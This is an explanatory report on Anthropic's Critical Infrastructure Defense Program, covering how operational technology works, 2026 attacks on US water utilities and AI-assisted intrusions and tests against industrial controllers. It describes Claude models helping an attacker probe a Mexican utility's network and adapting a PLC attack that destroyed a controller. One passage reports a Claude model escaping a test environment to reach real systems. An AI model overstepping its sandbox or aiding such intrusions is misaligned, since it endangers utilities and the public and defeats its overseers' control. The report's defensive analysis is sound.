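# The founding partners of Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

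## What operational technology is and why it is hard to defend

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that run physical processes such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term broadly enough to include building ventilation and electronic door locks. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that measures and controls an industrial process. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which will provide its Claude models, engineers and threat research to companies that protect such systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Eleven companies joined as founding partners. Understanding most of what they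 sell requires knowing how a plant's equipment receives commands, and a water utility is a simple example.

### From the screen to the pump

Suppose the level in a hilltop water tank is falling, and a technician in the control room wants a distant pump to refill it. The technician works at a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that displays the state of the plant and accepts changes to it. The technician usually enters a set point, a target level or pressure, and lower-level equipment determines how to reach it.

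The HMI passes the set point to a control server, the central computer of the utility's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. In a SCADA system, one control centre collects readings from scattered sites and sends commands back to them. Power grids, pipelines and railways use SCADA too. The server sends the set point by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at the pump station. The PLC is a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program.

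The PLC compares the set point with the latest reading from a level sensor. If the water level is too low, the PLC sends a signal to an actuator, a component that acts on the physical world. Here the actuator is the switch that starts the pump motor. As the tank fills, the reading rises, and the PLC stops the pump when the level reaches the target. Engineers call this circuit of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop, and NIST says one cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. The control server requests fresh data from the PLC at fixed intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and the technician's screen updates. A database called a historian stores the data.

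Engineers write the PLC's program on an engineering workstation and load it from there. Anyone who gains control of that computer, or reaches the PLC some other way, may be able to change what the pump does. An intruder who can falsify the readings can also mislead the technician about what the pump is doing. NIST lists both among the incidents a plant should prepare for, along with staff being unable to monitor or control the process.

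### Where the office network meets the control network

A utility also runs an ordinary office network for email, billing and planning. Early OT was almost entirely separate from that network and used its own specialised hardware and protocols. Utilities later began connecting the two because managers wanted live production data and suppliers wanted to diagnose faults remotely. Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, an opinion piece from Idaho National Laboratory, argues that owners made these connections for efficiency and deferred the security costs.

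The recommended design arranges the networks in layers. Sensors and actuators sit at the bottom, PLCs above them, control servers and HMIs above those, and the office network at the top, with the internet beyond it. A buffer called a demilitarized zone (DMZ), with a firewall on each side, separates the office from the control room, and no traffic should pass directly between the two.

*Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector* (Tang, Marron et al., 2026) describes how a supplier's engineer can log in from home. The connection passes the first firewall and ends at a server inside the buffer zone. That server checks the engineer's identity with more than a password, then opens a separate connection through the inner firewall to the machine the engineer has permission to use. The system logs every step. NIST also advises separate accounts for the two networks, so that a stolen office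 password does not give access to the control network, and suggests one-way gateways where data only needs to travel out.

Many utilities fall short of this. Tang and colleagues report that the United States had 49,680 community water systems in 2024, and that 54% of them served 500 people or fewer. A utility of that size may have a handful of staff who do everything, little money for upgrades, and equipment that works well but has no security features. The 447 very large systems, which supplied nearly 47% of customers, can often afford specialists.

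Even a careful design fails if somebody adds a way around it. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the PLCs attackers hit in July 2026 were connected directly to cellular modems, with no firewall or gateway in between, so the layers did not protect them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) told even well-run utilities to check for such modems, because a supplier or contractor may have installed one years ago without anyone recording it.

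### Why patches wait

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker could use. An office laptop can usually be fixed with a patch that installs automatically overnight, but Constantin notes that a known flaw in a plant can remain unfixed for years.

OT is hard to defend partly because it is old. NIST estimates that office computers last three to five years, while OT components commonly last 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. Many outlive the manufacturer's support and then receive no more patches. When a patch exists, both the manufacturer and the plant need to test it thoroughly before it is installed. Installation may mean stopping a process that people depend on, so the owner has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead. Even a short delay in a program's response, which would hardly matter in an office, can disrupt equipment that depends on exact timing.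 NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Some suppliers also withdraw support if a customer installs outside security software without their approval.

Even quick patching would not solve everything. Older devices may have no passwords, encryption or error logs, and too little computing power to add them. Many old industrial protocols also lack authentication, so a PLC will carry out a correctly formed command without checking who sent it. In that case there is no bug to patch, because the device is working as designed.

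These constraints limit what a better AI model can do for a plant. It may find a flaw sooner or draft a repair, but the plant must still test the repair and wait for a planned outage to install it. Anthropic acknowledged at the program's launch that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

Defenders therefore rely heavily on compensating controls, which lower the risk from a flaw without patching it, for instance by blocking the network path to the device. Tang and colleagues demonstrated another kind, using add-on boxes on the line to encrypt traffic that had travelled as readable text in Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol. A much cruder control is the key switch found on many PLCs, which blocks changes to the stored program when left in the "run" position. This costs nothing, but someone has to go and turn the key whenever the program needs a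 legitimate update.

To apply any of these, a utility must know what it owns. An asset inventory lists every device on a network, with its model, software version and connections. Compiling one is difficult, partly because of forgotten modems and partly because ordinary scanning tools send queries that can disturb old controllers. The usual solution is passive monitoring, which means watching a copy of the network traffic without sending anything to the devices. This method misses any device that sends no traffic or communicates only on an unmonitored part of the network.

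The same copied traffic can reveal an intrusion, for example when a PLC's settings are changed while no maintenance is scheduled. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, lists an inventory as its first step and recommends this kind of monitoring. It names products from two founding partners, Dragos and Nozomi Networks, as examples, with a disclaimer that this is not an endorsement.

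The kind of security software used in offices is still useful on endpoints, which are computers, such as engineers' workstations and servers, that can run it. A PLC generally can't run such software, but protecting the endpoints around it still matters because the engineering workstation is authorized to reprogram it.

### Attacks on water and power in 2026

On 7 April 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency jointly warned of an Iranian-affiliated campaign that had disrupted OT at some American organisations (EPA, 2026). The targets included drinking water and wastewater systems. A larger wave of attacks came in late July.

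The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents at utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. The attackers cut staff off from PLCs made by Rockwell Automation, another founding partner. Utilities could no longer monitor the connected equipment, and some could no longer control it. Reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into unpressurized pipes. CISA recorded boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The severity at each utility depended on what the PLC was used for and whether staff could still run the plant by hand.

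The number of reported attacks grew over the following weeks. NBC News reported attacks on more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone, according to a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University. In Georgia, Clayton County officials investigated a possible cyberattack after parts of the county temporarily lost water service (Kann and Yamanouchi, 2026, *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?*). By late August, CISA had confirmed malicious activity during July against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems (SecureWorld, 2026, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*). That figure counts systems targeted, many of which may have suffered little or no disruption.

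The attackers seem to have chosen victims more for their exposed systems than for their importance. One was Braham, a small town in Minnesota, where the attackers failed to compromise the water supply. Its mayor, Nate George, said in OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) that the target was "the internet access points and the vulnerable technology", which Braham happened to have.

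The power sector has had at least one serious attack. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (25 August 2026) relayed a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown, which did not affect the wider electricity supply. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown, so it is hard to draw lessons from the attack. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Axios he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Investigators in Minnesota had not publicly blamed anyone by the end of July.

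### What AI adds to the attacks

The experts Axios interviewed broadly agreed that AI has reduced the time and expertise intruders need to get into utilities, but has not changed how they get in. Mueller said an attacker who wanted to interfere with an unfamiliar controller once had to buy the device or work through its manuals, but a model can now supply much of that knowledge.

The best official evidence is the August warning from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA that attackers were using AI-written tools against Siemens PLCs at American sites. The agencies judged that using these tools "dramatically" reduced the skill and time such work requires, and that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption.

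The published evidence does not show that AI caused the July outages. Neither the FBI and EPA notice of 30 July nor CISA's bulletin of the same day mentions AI. When the notice was issued, the FBI had seen the lockouts only on Rockwell controllers. Attackers need little skill to break into controllers that are exposed to the open internet and have weak passwords.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, using more than 350 recovered files. An unknown attacker who had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems entered the office network in January 2026 and worked with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude identified a server that led towards the control systems, rated it a valuable target and tried to get in. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the OT. Dragos concluded that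 the models added no new capability for attacking industrial systems, but found the route to the control network within hours, considerably faster than a person would have. Dragos sells OT monitoring, so its advice that utilities need more of it calls for some caution. Its finding that talk of autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure went beyond the evidence is easier to trust, because alarm would have helped its sales more.

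In a laboratory test, researchers at the security company Forescout had Claude adapt a working attack on one programmable logic controller (PLC) to another PLC model, without access to the device's source code. According to *$536 and 8 Hours* (Paganini, 2026), this took eight hours and cost $536, and the researchers had to guide Claude a good deal. A later AI-written attempt accidentally destroyed the controller, so an attacker who does not understand a device can still wreck it. The test drew attention in the trade press partly because water utilities use this kind of PLC, as Jones (2026) points out in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*.

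In the other test, conducted for defence in summer 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to rehearse attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. A utility that can rehearse that fast can change a defence and test it again the same day. Newer models have long since overtaken the one used, Claude Sonnet 4, so the figure probably understates what is possible now. In both tests, though, specialists did the preparation and were in charge, so neither shows what a novice could do alone.

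Faster attacks are a particular problem for an industry that schedules its repairs weeks ahead. Steffenson concludes that operators, meaning the utilities and companies that run infrastructure, cannot count on making repairs before attackers strike and should design their systems so that a cyberattack cannot cause the worst failures. For example, a mechanical relief valve opens at a fixed pressure whatever the PLC commands. Steffenson does not propose disconnecting plants wholesale, and argues that redesign looks more affordable as the costs of monitoring and incident response rise. The essay gives no cost figures, and a town with two people running its waterworks may be unable to afford even a modest rebuild.

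## What Anthropic offers the partners and what it has not said

Through the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, Anthropic helps companies that sell equipment, monitoring or advice to utilities, and expects those companies to pass on the benefit. A small utility, such as a town waterworks run by two people, receives nothing directly. Anthropic (2026) announced the program on 8 October as one half of the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which it called a long-term commitment. The other half concerns open-source software and began the same day with OSS Scanner, a free scanning service.

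### The announcement

Partners get access to Anthropic's most capable models, on-site engineers and threat research. News coverage of the launch left unclear whether "on-site" means a partner's offices or a customer's plant. The threat research probably draws on what Anthropic sees its own users do. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September report on people who tried to use Claude for malicious operations. A company that can study an intruder's exchanges with a model has evidence that a firm monitoring a plant's network lacks, but it is only an inference that partners will receive such evidence.

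Anthropic named power grids, water systems and transport networks as the sectors whose OT it wants to secure first, and put the protection of government systems under the same heading. According to Constantin, it described the eleven founding partners as the consultancies, security companies and equipment makers that operators already rely on. Sorted by their main business, they are:

- Security companies: CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks
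- Equipment makers: Hitachi and Rockwell Automation
- Consultancies: Accenture, Booz Allen, Deloitte and PwC

Sabin (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that the partners are to use Anthropic's resources to find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems. Anthropic told Axios that several partners already use Claude for this.

According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026), Anthropic began with what it called a "small cohort of providers" to learn which strategies are most effective and practical. Neither Axios nor CyberScoop reports how Anthropic will judge whether a strategy has worked, how many utilities it hopes to reach or when it might admit more partners.

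### Why the help goes through suppliers

Anthropic says it works with partners because the people who defend infrastructure have decades of experience but too few resources, and it would rather support them than replace them. The way plants operate provides further reasons to do so. Manufacturers object to security software they have not approved, but this is less of an obstacle when the manufacturer is a partner. Suppliers also reach many sites. Anthropic could not send an engineer to each of the nearly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, but a controller maker that fixes a flaw can offer the fix to every customer with that model.

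A utility has to be a partner's customer to benefit, which is an obvious weakness because many of the smallest cannot afford a monitoring product or a consultancy. Large operators have another route, as CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has offered some of them models and technical support directly, for scanning and patching code, responding to incidents and staging mock attacks.

Anthropic had tried a similar division of labour with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the American government laboratory that used Claude to rehearse attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. The laboratory wanted to speed up adversary emulation, which means reproducing a particular attacker's methods to find out whether the defences would detect and stop them. Its researchers built a scaffold, software that surrounds a model and lets it act on a computer network. They could describe an attack in ordinary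 language, and Claude would turn it into a series of actions using tools the team had already written. The simulated plant was one of several test platforms the laboratory runs for CISA.

Anthropic wrote that neither it nor the laboratory could have done the work alone, because the laboratory had the expertise and realistic equipment and Anthropic had the model. In the program, the founding partners fill the laboratory's role.

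However, the test is weak evidence for the program. The time saved is only the laboratory's estimate, and Anthropic's account of the test, published on 8 January 2026, includes no direct timing comparison with human experts. It also omits how many attacks the team tried, how many succeeded and whether the plant's defences improved as a result.

### What Project Glasswing found and left unfixed

The program's direct predecessor is Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which later became founding partners of the program, were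 in this first group.

Infrastructure was poorly represented at first. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* criticised the choice of launch partners, all American and mainly technology companies. It noted that they included no European cybersecurity agency and none of the federal agencies legally responsible for protecting particular infrastructure sectors. Those agencies are the main federal contact for operators with little money, so leaving them out made it harder for help to reach small utilities.

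Anthropic addressed part of this criticism on 2 June, when it extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power and water among the new industries. Many of the new organisations were vendors whose code others depend on, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. As with the October program, the reasoning is that fixing a flaw at the supplier protects more people than fixing it at one site, provided customers install the fix.

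By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that this scan found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic estimated 6,202 of them were high or critical. Independent reviewers had examined 1,752 of the findings rated high or critical and confirmed over 90% of them.

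Flaws were being found in such numbers that confirming and fixing them became the harder work. False alarms were fairly rare among the serious findings, but reviewers had checked only a little over a quarter of them. Each confirmed flaw then needs a private report to whoever maintains the code, a patch, a test of the patch and a release, and every user has to install the update. Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck, and that it would gradually move its support towards those steps. Many Glasswing partners were already using Mythos to write patches and to check new software before release.

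When it launched the Cyber Mission four months later, Anthropic acknowledged that despite the many vulnerabilities partners had uncovered, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". By October, Glasswing partners had made 129,000 verified findings and Anthropic's own scanning had produced 5,500, according to *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post that repeats Anthropic's figures. The post fairly objects that verifying a flaw does not fix it. The October total also cannot safely be compared with June's 10,000, because the June figure counted only serious flaws and the October one may include minor ones.

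For OT, even a count of released patches would overstate progress, because plants install them slowly. A better measure would be how many working plants had installed a fix or put a compensating control in place. Anthropic's June update includes no such figure for Glasswing.

Anthropic also had a reason to hurry. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The first six of those months ended in December 2026.

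### Who may use the stronger models

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the generally available Claude models block most security work because the same skill that lets a defender confirm a vulnerability lets an attacker exploit it. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes these blocks for people and organisations whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. It is separate from the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, but it sets the published rules on who may use the strongest models for security work.

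For about six months, Anthropic ran it alongside Project Glasswing. Glasswing members had Mythos, while other vetted defenders had the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. The gap began to narrow in August, when *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could run a newer Mythos model inside Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning code and suggesting patches. It also promised wider access.

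That came on 6 October, two days before the Cyber Mission. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) described it as expanding access to the most powerful models with fewer safeguards. All approved users can now use Mythos, and three tiers determine what they may do with it. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a web-hosting company's blog, says the change merged Glasswing into the verification scheme. The terms below come from *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page for applicants.

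| Tier | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized mock attacks and development of the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

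Anthropic says Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators. It reserves the top tier, Specialized Access, for teams that are authorized to test infrastructure systems by attacking them and can show what they are unable to do at the tier below. Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government and sets no target date for a decision, while it aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. At every tier, Anthropic forbids physical damage, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), and mass destruction of data or devices.

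Applicants must also secure their own accounts. For the two higher tiers, an organisation must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins, among other measures. Defense Access has lighter requirements at first, but from 15 December 2026 it will also require phishing-resistant logins and prohibit long-lived access keys. These conditions make sense because the service would be valuable to an attacker who stole a password.

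The rules on customers matter more for the founding partners. Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that wants to use its access on behalf of customers needs a second approval for each service or product, and Anthropic can remove it from the scheme for going ahead without one. Two forms of customer work are open to applicants:

- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude and review the results. The customer receives only the finished work.
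- In a constrained product, customers use defensive software with Claude inside it, but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. This is available only at the Defense Access level.

Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the less restricted model themselves. A consultancy assessing a water utility would easily fit the managed-service rules. A monitoring company could build Claude into software that ranks alerts, but it could not offer a chat window where a plant technician could question the less restricted model. This limit does not apply to the generally available models, which can already review code, help patch known issues and sort through security alerts.

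The claim that the founding partners must follow these rules is an inference, because neither Axios nor CyberScoop reports which Claude models the partners receive or whether they had to apply through the verification scheme. Anthropic may have agreed to separate terms with some of them.

Anthropic also requires data retention from participants so that it can monitor for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for certain models can avoid this, but only for internal work. If the same terms apply in the program, Anthropic may keep a copy of a utility's asset inventory or network plan when a partner gives it to Claude, and the utility will want to know for how long. Anthropic is preparing an arrangement that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but it was not yet generally available when the help page was last checked in early December.

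### The scheme for state and local governments

A public water utility may have a better chance of getting direct help from an earlier program. In June, Anthropic set aside up to $15 million in credits for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each. Anthropic said it might open more places to large local bodies, including the special districts that support power, water, transit and ports.

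Participants receive credits for Anthropic's publicly available products, which do not include Mythos. They also receive written procedures for cyber defence, ready-made task templates for Claude, weekly training and support from Anthropic's technical staff. Governments join in groups and can learn from one another. California and Texas were among the first to sign up. Anthropic said that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours, but StateScoop's report does not give their severity or the number the state has fixed.

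The timing helped, because state and local governments were losing federal support for cybersecurity, including grants and a centre for sharing information about threats. But at the maximum award, $15 million would cover only 150 governments. Credits also cannot pay for the outage, the replacement controller or the extra employee that a small utility may need.

The program's reach by October is slightly unclear. Constantin writes that Anthropic said it had given models and technical support to more than half of US states. CyberScoop writes that Anthropic said it had offered this help, which would include states that had not yet used it.

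### Who pays, and who tests the fixes

Anthropic has not said whether the founding partners get free access to its models or who covers the computing costs, Sabin reported on the day of the launch. By contrast, Anthropic published sums for its other schemes: up to $100 million for Glasswing, $15 million for state and local governments, and $35 million in credits for open-source security, announced in August. CyberScoop mentions that Anthropic has provided free technology for defensive work, but this refers to earlier efforts.

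Who pays for the computing will affect who benefits. If the partners pay, they will probably recover the cost from customers, and the cheapest service contracts may not include Claude at all. If Anthropic pays, it will need to decide how much work to fund and for how long. A utility that relies on a subsidised service could face a new bill when the subsidy ends, which is awkward for public bodies that set their budgets a year or more ahead.

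Sabin also found it unclear how partners will test and install fixes without disrupting the utilities. A partner could try a patch on spare equipment or on a simulated plant like the one at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Either would catch many problems, but a real plant may contain old devices and undocumented changes that the test setup lacks. None of the launch coverage identifies who would be responsible for damage if a patch failed at a working plant.

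Mock attacks bring a further risk because a test can accidentally reach live systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems, according to the summary on Anthropic's *Security* page. Those were tests of the models' abilities, unrelated to the partners' work. Even so, a utility would have good reason to ask how a partner keeps Claude away from working controllers during an exercise, and whether the separation depends on network equipment or only on instructions to the model.

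Anthropic appears to have said little publicly about the program since the launch. As of 4 December 2026, the only newer item on its security page was a joint statement about cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Anthropic had not announced any further partners there, or any results from the first eleven.

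## Dragos: threat intelligence and incident response for industrial systems

Dragos is an operational technology (OT) security company based in Hanover, Maryland. Robert M. Lee, its chief executive, co-founded it in 2016. The company sells software for monitoring plant networks and research on the groups that attack them, and it investigates incidents for customers. Dragos (2026) claims nine of the ten largest American electric utilities as customers.

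Dragos appears to have published nothing about its role as a founding partner. Judging from what it sells and its earlier work with Claude, its most likely contribution is its knowledge of industrial equipment and attackers.

### From copied traffic to an alert

The company's main product is the Dragos Platform. Its white paper *The Vital Role of xOT-Native Network Visibility and Security Monitoring* (2026) describes how the platform works. A utility first installs sensors at points where traffic from many devices comes together. The network switch at each point copies traffic to the sensor. Dragos recommends sensors at every level from the PLCs up to the buffer zone beside the office network. Organisations often monitor only that buffer zone and miss what happens among the controllers.

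The platform then decodes the copied messages. It can decode more than 600 industrial protocols. In Modbus, for instance, every message includes a function code, a number that specifies whether a PLC should report a value or change one. From the decoded message, an analyst can see that a workstation changed a tank's target level, and when. A tool that cannot read Modbus shows only that the two machines exchanged data.

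The platform uses the same traffic to build an inventory of devices, with each one's maker, model and firmware (its built-in software). Passive monitoring misses silent devices, so the platform can also send read-only queries designed for OT or import the files engineers used to configure the plant. It also reads firewall and switch settings to work out how the network is actually connected, which may differ from the official diagram. A forgotten cellular modem could still go undetected, because it bypasses the firewall and its traffic may never pass a sensor.

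With a picture of the plant in place, the platform looks for trouble in four ways:

- It learns the normal pattern of traffic and flags departures from it.
- It compares device settings with an approved version.
- It searches for traces of past attacks, such as a known malicious internet address.
- It looks for the methods of known attackers, whatever tools they use.

The last of these matters most against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the plant's own engineering software. There is no malware to find, and each action may look like routine maintenance. Dragos studies how particular groups behave and writes detections to match. It tracks at least 26 groups and gives them its own names. *Launched*, Dragos' summary of its review of 2025, reports that one of them, Voltzite, copied configuration files and alarm data from engineering workstations to learn what makes a process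 stop. Another, Kamacite, spent March to July 2025 probing American operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways together. An engineer has little reason to contact all of these from an unfamiliar address, so a detection can check for that combination.

The platform can combine several such alerts into one account of an attack, so analysts have fewer alerts to read. Dragos sends customers new detections every week. An attacker could use a new method before the next update, although the checks for unusual traffic might still detect the attack.

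In June 2026, Lee wrote in Dragos' *Meeting the Market and Mission Moment* that attackers were using AI to learn about OT faster and work at a larger scale, making severe attacks more frequent. That claim goes further than Dragos' findings on the Monterrey water utility, where AI models sped up the intrusion but added no new capability. Lee cited no cases, so the Monterrey findings are the stronger evidence.

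### When something has gone wrong

The platform includes playbooks, step-by-step instructions written by Dragos' experts, for common kinds of incident. It keeps a case file for the investigation and can store the original network traffic for replay, which is valuable because a command to a PLC may leave no other trace. About 30% of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025 began with an operational problem that staff could not explain. In most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm a cyberattack, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*.

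SecureWorld also reports that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have monitoring. Dragos found adequate monitoring in 46% of its assessments, but organisations that hire Dragos probably take more care over security than most.

A utility can also pay Dragos' analysts to monitor its network around the clock, through a service called OT Watch Complete. The analysts pass on only the threats they have confirmed. Customers with a response retainer can expect first contact within an hour of calling and analysis within four. In 73% of Dragos' response cases to date, attackers used stolen logins for a remote-access connection or for a jump host, the intermediate server that outside engineers use to reach the plant.

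Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups that hit about 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 groups the year before. It believes the true number of victims is much higher, because companies often record an attack on a Windows server as an office IT incident even when that server runs SCADA software. Every OT ransomware case Dragos responded to that year involved significant disruption. But companies are more likely to call in responders when the damage is serious, so these cases are weak evidence about the average attack.

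In 56% of Dragos' penetration tests, which are authorized mock attacks, testers misused legitimate tools without setting off an alert. Dragos does not break this figure down by monitoring product in its summary, so the figure shows that detection is often poor, but not whether the Dragos Platform does better than its competitors.

### Now, Next, Never

The platform also uses the asset inventory to match each device with published vulnerabilities. Dragos then sorts these into three groups by how urgently a plant should address them. The table shows its results for 2025 beside the figures in its August 2026 white paper.

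| Group | Dragos' advice | Share in 2025 | Share in the white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Act immediately | 3% | 3–6% |
| Next | Use compensating controls, or wait for planned maintenance | 71% | About 68% |
| Never | Watch for signs of an attack, but do not spend effort on a fix | 27% | About 29% |

CVSS, the usual severity score for flaws, was designed with office IT in mind. According to Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management*, the company instead checks first whether attackers already use a flaw, which was true of about 4% in 2025. It then considers whether an attacker could reach the affected system and what that system controls. A flaw that may matter little in an isolated machine could give an attacker a route to the whole plant if it is in a remote-access server. Dragos also gives more weight to flaws that help an intruder move from the office network towards the controllers,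 even if they do not affect industrial equipment directly.

Some flaws with high severity scores end up in the "Never" group because fixing them would achieve little. For example, a PLC might have a bug in its login page but also carry out any correctly formed command from the network. Patching the bug would still leave attackers the easier route of sending commands directly.

The 3% figure is the share of the vulnerabilities Dragos assessed in 2025 that it placed in the "Now" group. Dragos also gives a range of 3–6% in the white paper and on its product page, *Vulnerability Management*, but doesn't explain how it derived the range. The other two shares in the white paper leave about 3%, so the range may reflect results from several years. Dragos' accounts of 2025 also differ. Another summary of the year puts the urgent share at 2% and the share of flaws with wrong severity scores at 25%,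 compared with 15% in *OT Vulnerability Management*. Dragos describes its criteria in these accounts but gives no formula, so an outsider cannot recalculate the result.

Even with that uncertainty, the broad finding is useful to a plant that can stop its equipment only a few times a year, because the plant can save those outages for the few flaws that justify them. Many of the other flaws have no patch to install. A quarter of the advisories published in 2025 offered neither a patch nor another remedy, and Dragos had to supply alternative measures for 52%.

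The percentages describe published flaws across the industry, so a particular plant may have many urgent ones or none. They also leave out risks that don't involve a published flaw, such as a PLC on the open internet with a weak password. A utility could address every flaw in the "Now" group and still be vulnerable to an attack like those of July 2026.

The ranking is also limited because it relies partly on what attackers have done so far. If attackers can use AI to adapt an attack to a new PLC as quickly as Forescout's researchers did, a flaw that could safely wait for maintenance last month may now be urgent. Operators may also learn of the change late. In several cases, Dragos told a manufacturer that attackers were exploiting a flaw, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere.

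### Searching its own products with Claude Mythos

Bloomberg's *Dragos CEO Says He Won’t Drop Anthropic Without a Formal Order* (2026) reports that Dragos was using Anthropic's products by March 2026, when Lee said it would stop only on a formal government order. Dragos later joined Project Glasswing. Some in the industry were annoyed that so few operational technology companies had access to Mythos at first. A person quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) said that the people who chose the first participants "weren't thinking in those terms".

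Dragos used Claude Mythos Preview to search its own products for unknown vulnerabilities. Jon Lavender writes in *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure* that the company did this to protect its software and to learn how well advanced models handle the kinds of software found in OT. Protecting Dragos' software matters because a monitoring platform holds a detailed map of each customer's plant.

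Lavender, the company's chief technology officer, points out that developers had built and tested most AI flaw-finding tools on ordinary IT systems. OT software stays in service much longer, and a flaw in it can have different consequences. A model that does well on a web browser or an office server may therefore do poorly on industrial software, or misjudge which flaws are dangerous there.

Dragos' own products provide only part of the answer to that question. They process industrial protocols, but they run on servers, and in that respect they are more like ordinary business software than PLC firmware. Forescout's experiment used real controllers, so it tested more directly what a model can do with such devices.

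Lavender reports no results in the undated announcement. Dragos promised to give Anthropic its findings for the combined Glasswing figures and to share what it learned with other defenders. Anthropic's published totals may therefore already include any flaws found in Dragos's products, but they do not show how many there were or whether Dragos has fixed them.

### The EmberAI assistant

In September 2025, Dragos announced that it was using AI internally to speed up its analysis of vulnerabilities. On 23 June 2026, it released EmberAI, an assistant for customers inside the Dragos Platform. Dragos says EmberAI draws on the company's records of attacks, devices and vulnerabilities, along with data from the customer's own network.

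Analysts can ask EmberAI questions in ordinary English. *The AI That Actually Knows OT* (2026), a Dragos brochure, gives examples such as asking it to list every device that first appeared in the past week, or to check whether recent attacks on Rockwell equipment could affect the plant. For the second request, someone would otherwise have to read the reports, find the affected models and compare them with the inventory. EmberAI can also sort alerts and draft incident summaries. Dragos claims that the tool reduces hours of work to minutes, but gives no measurements in the brochure or the launch announcement.

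The brochure's claim that every analyst can perform like an OT expert "from day one" is more doubtful, because EmberAI can only use what the platform has recorded. If the inventory lacks a PLC at a remote pump station, the assistant may wrongly tell a newcomer that the plant has no affected equipment, whereas an experienced engineer might remember the pump station.

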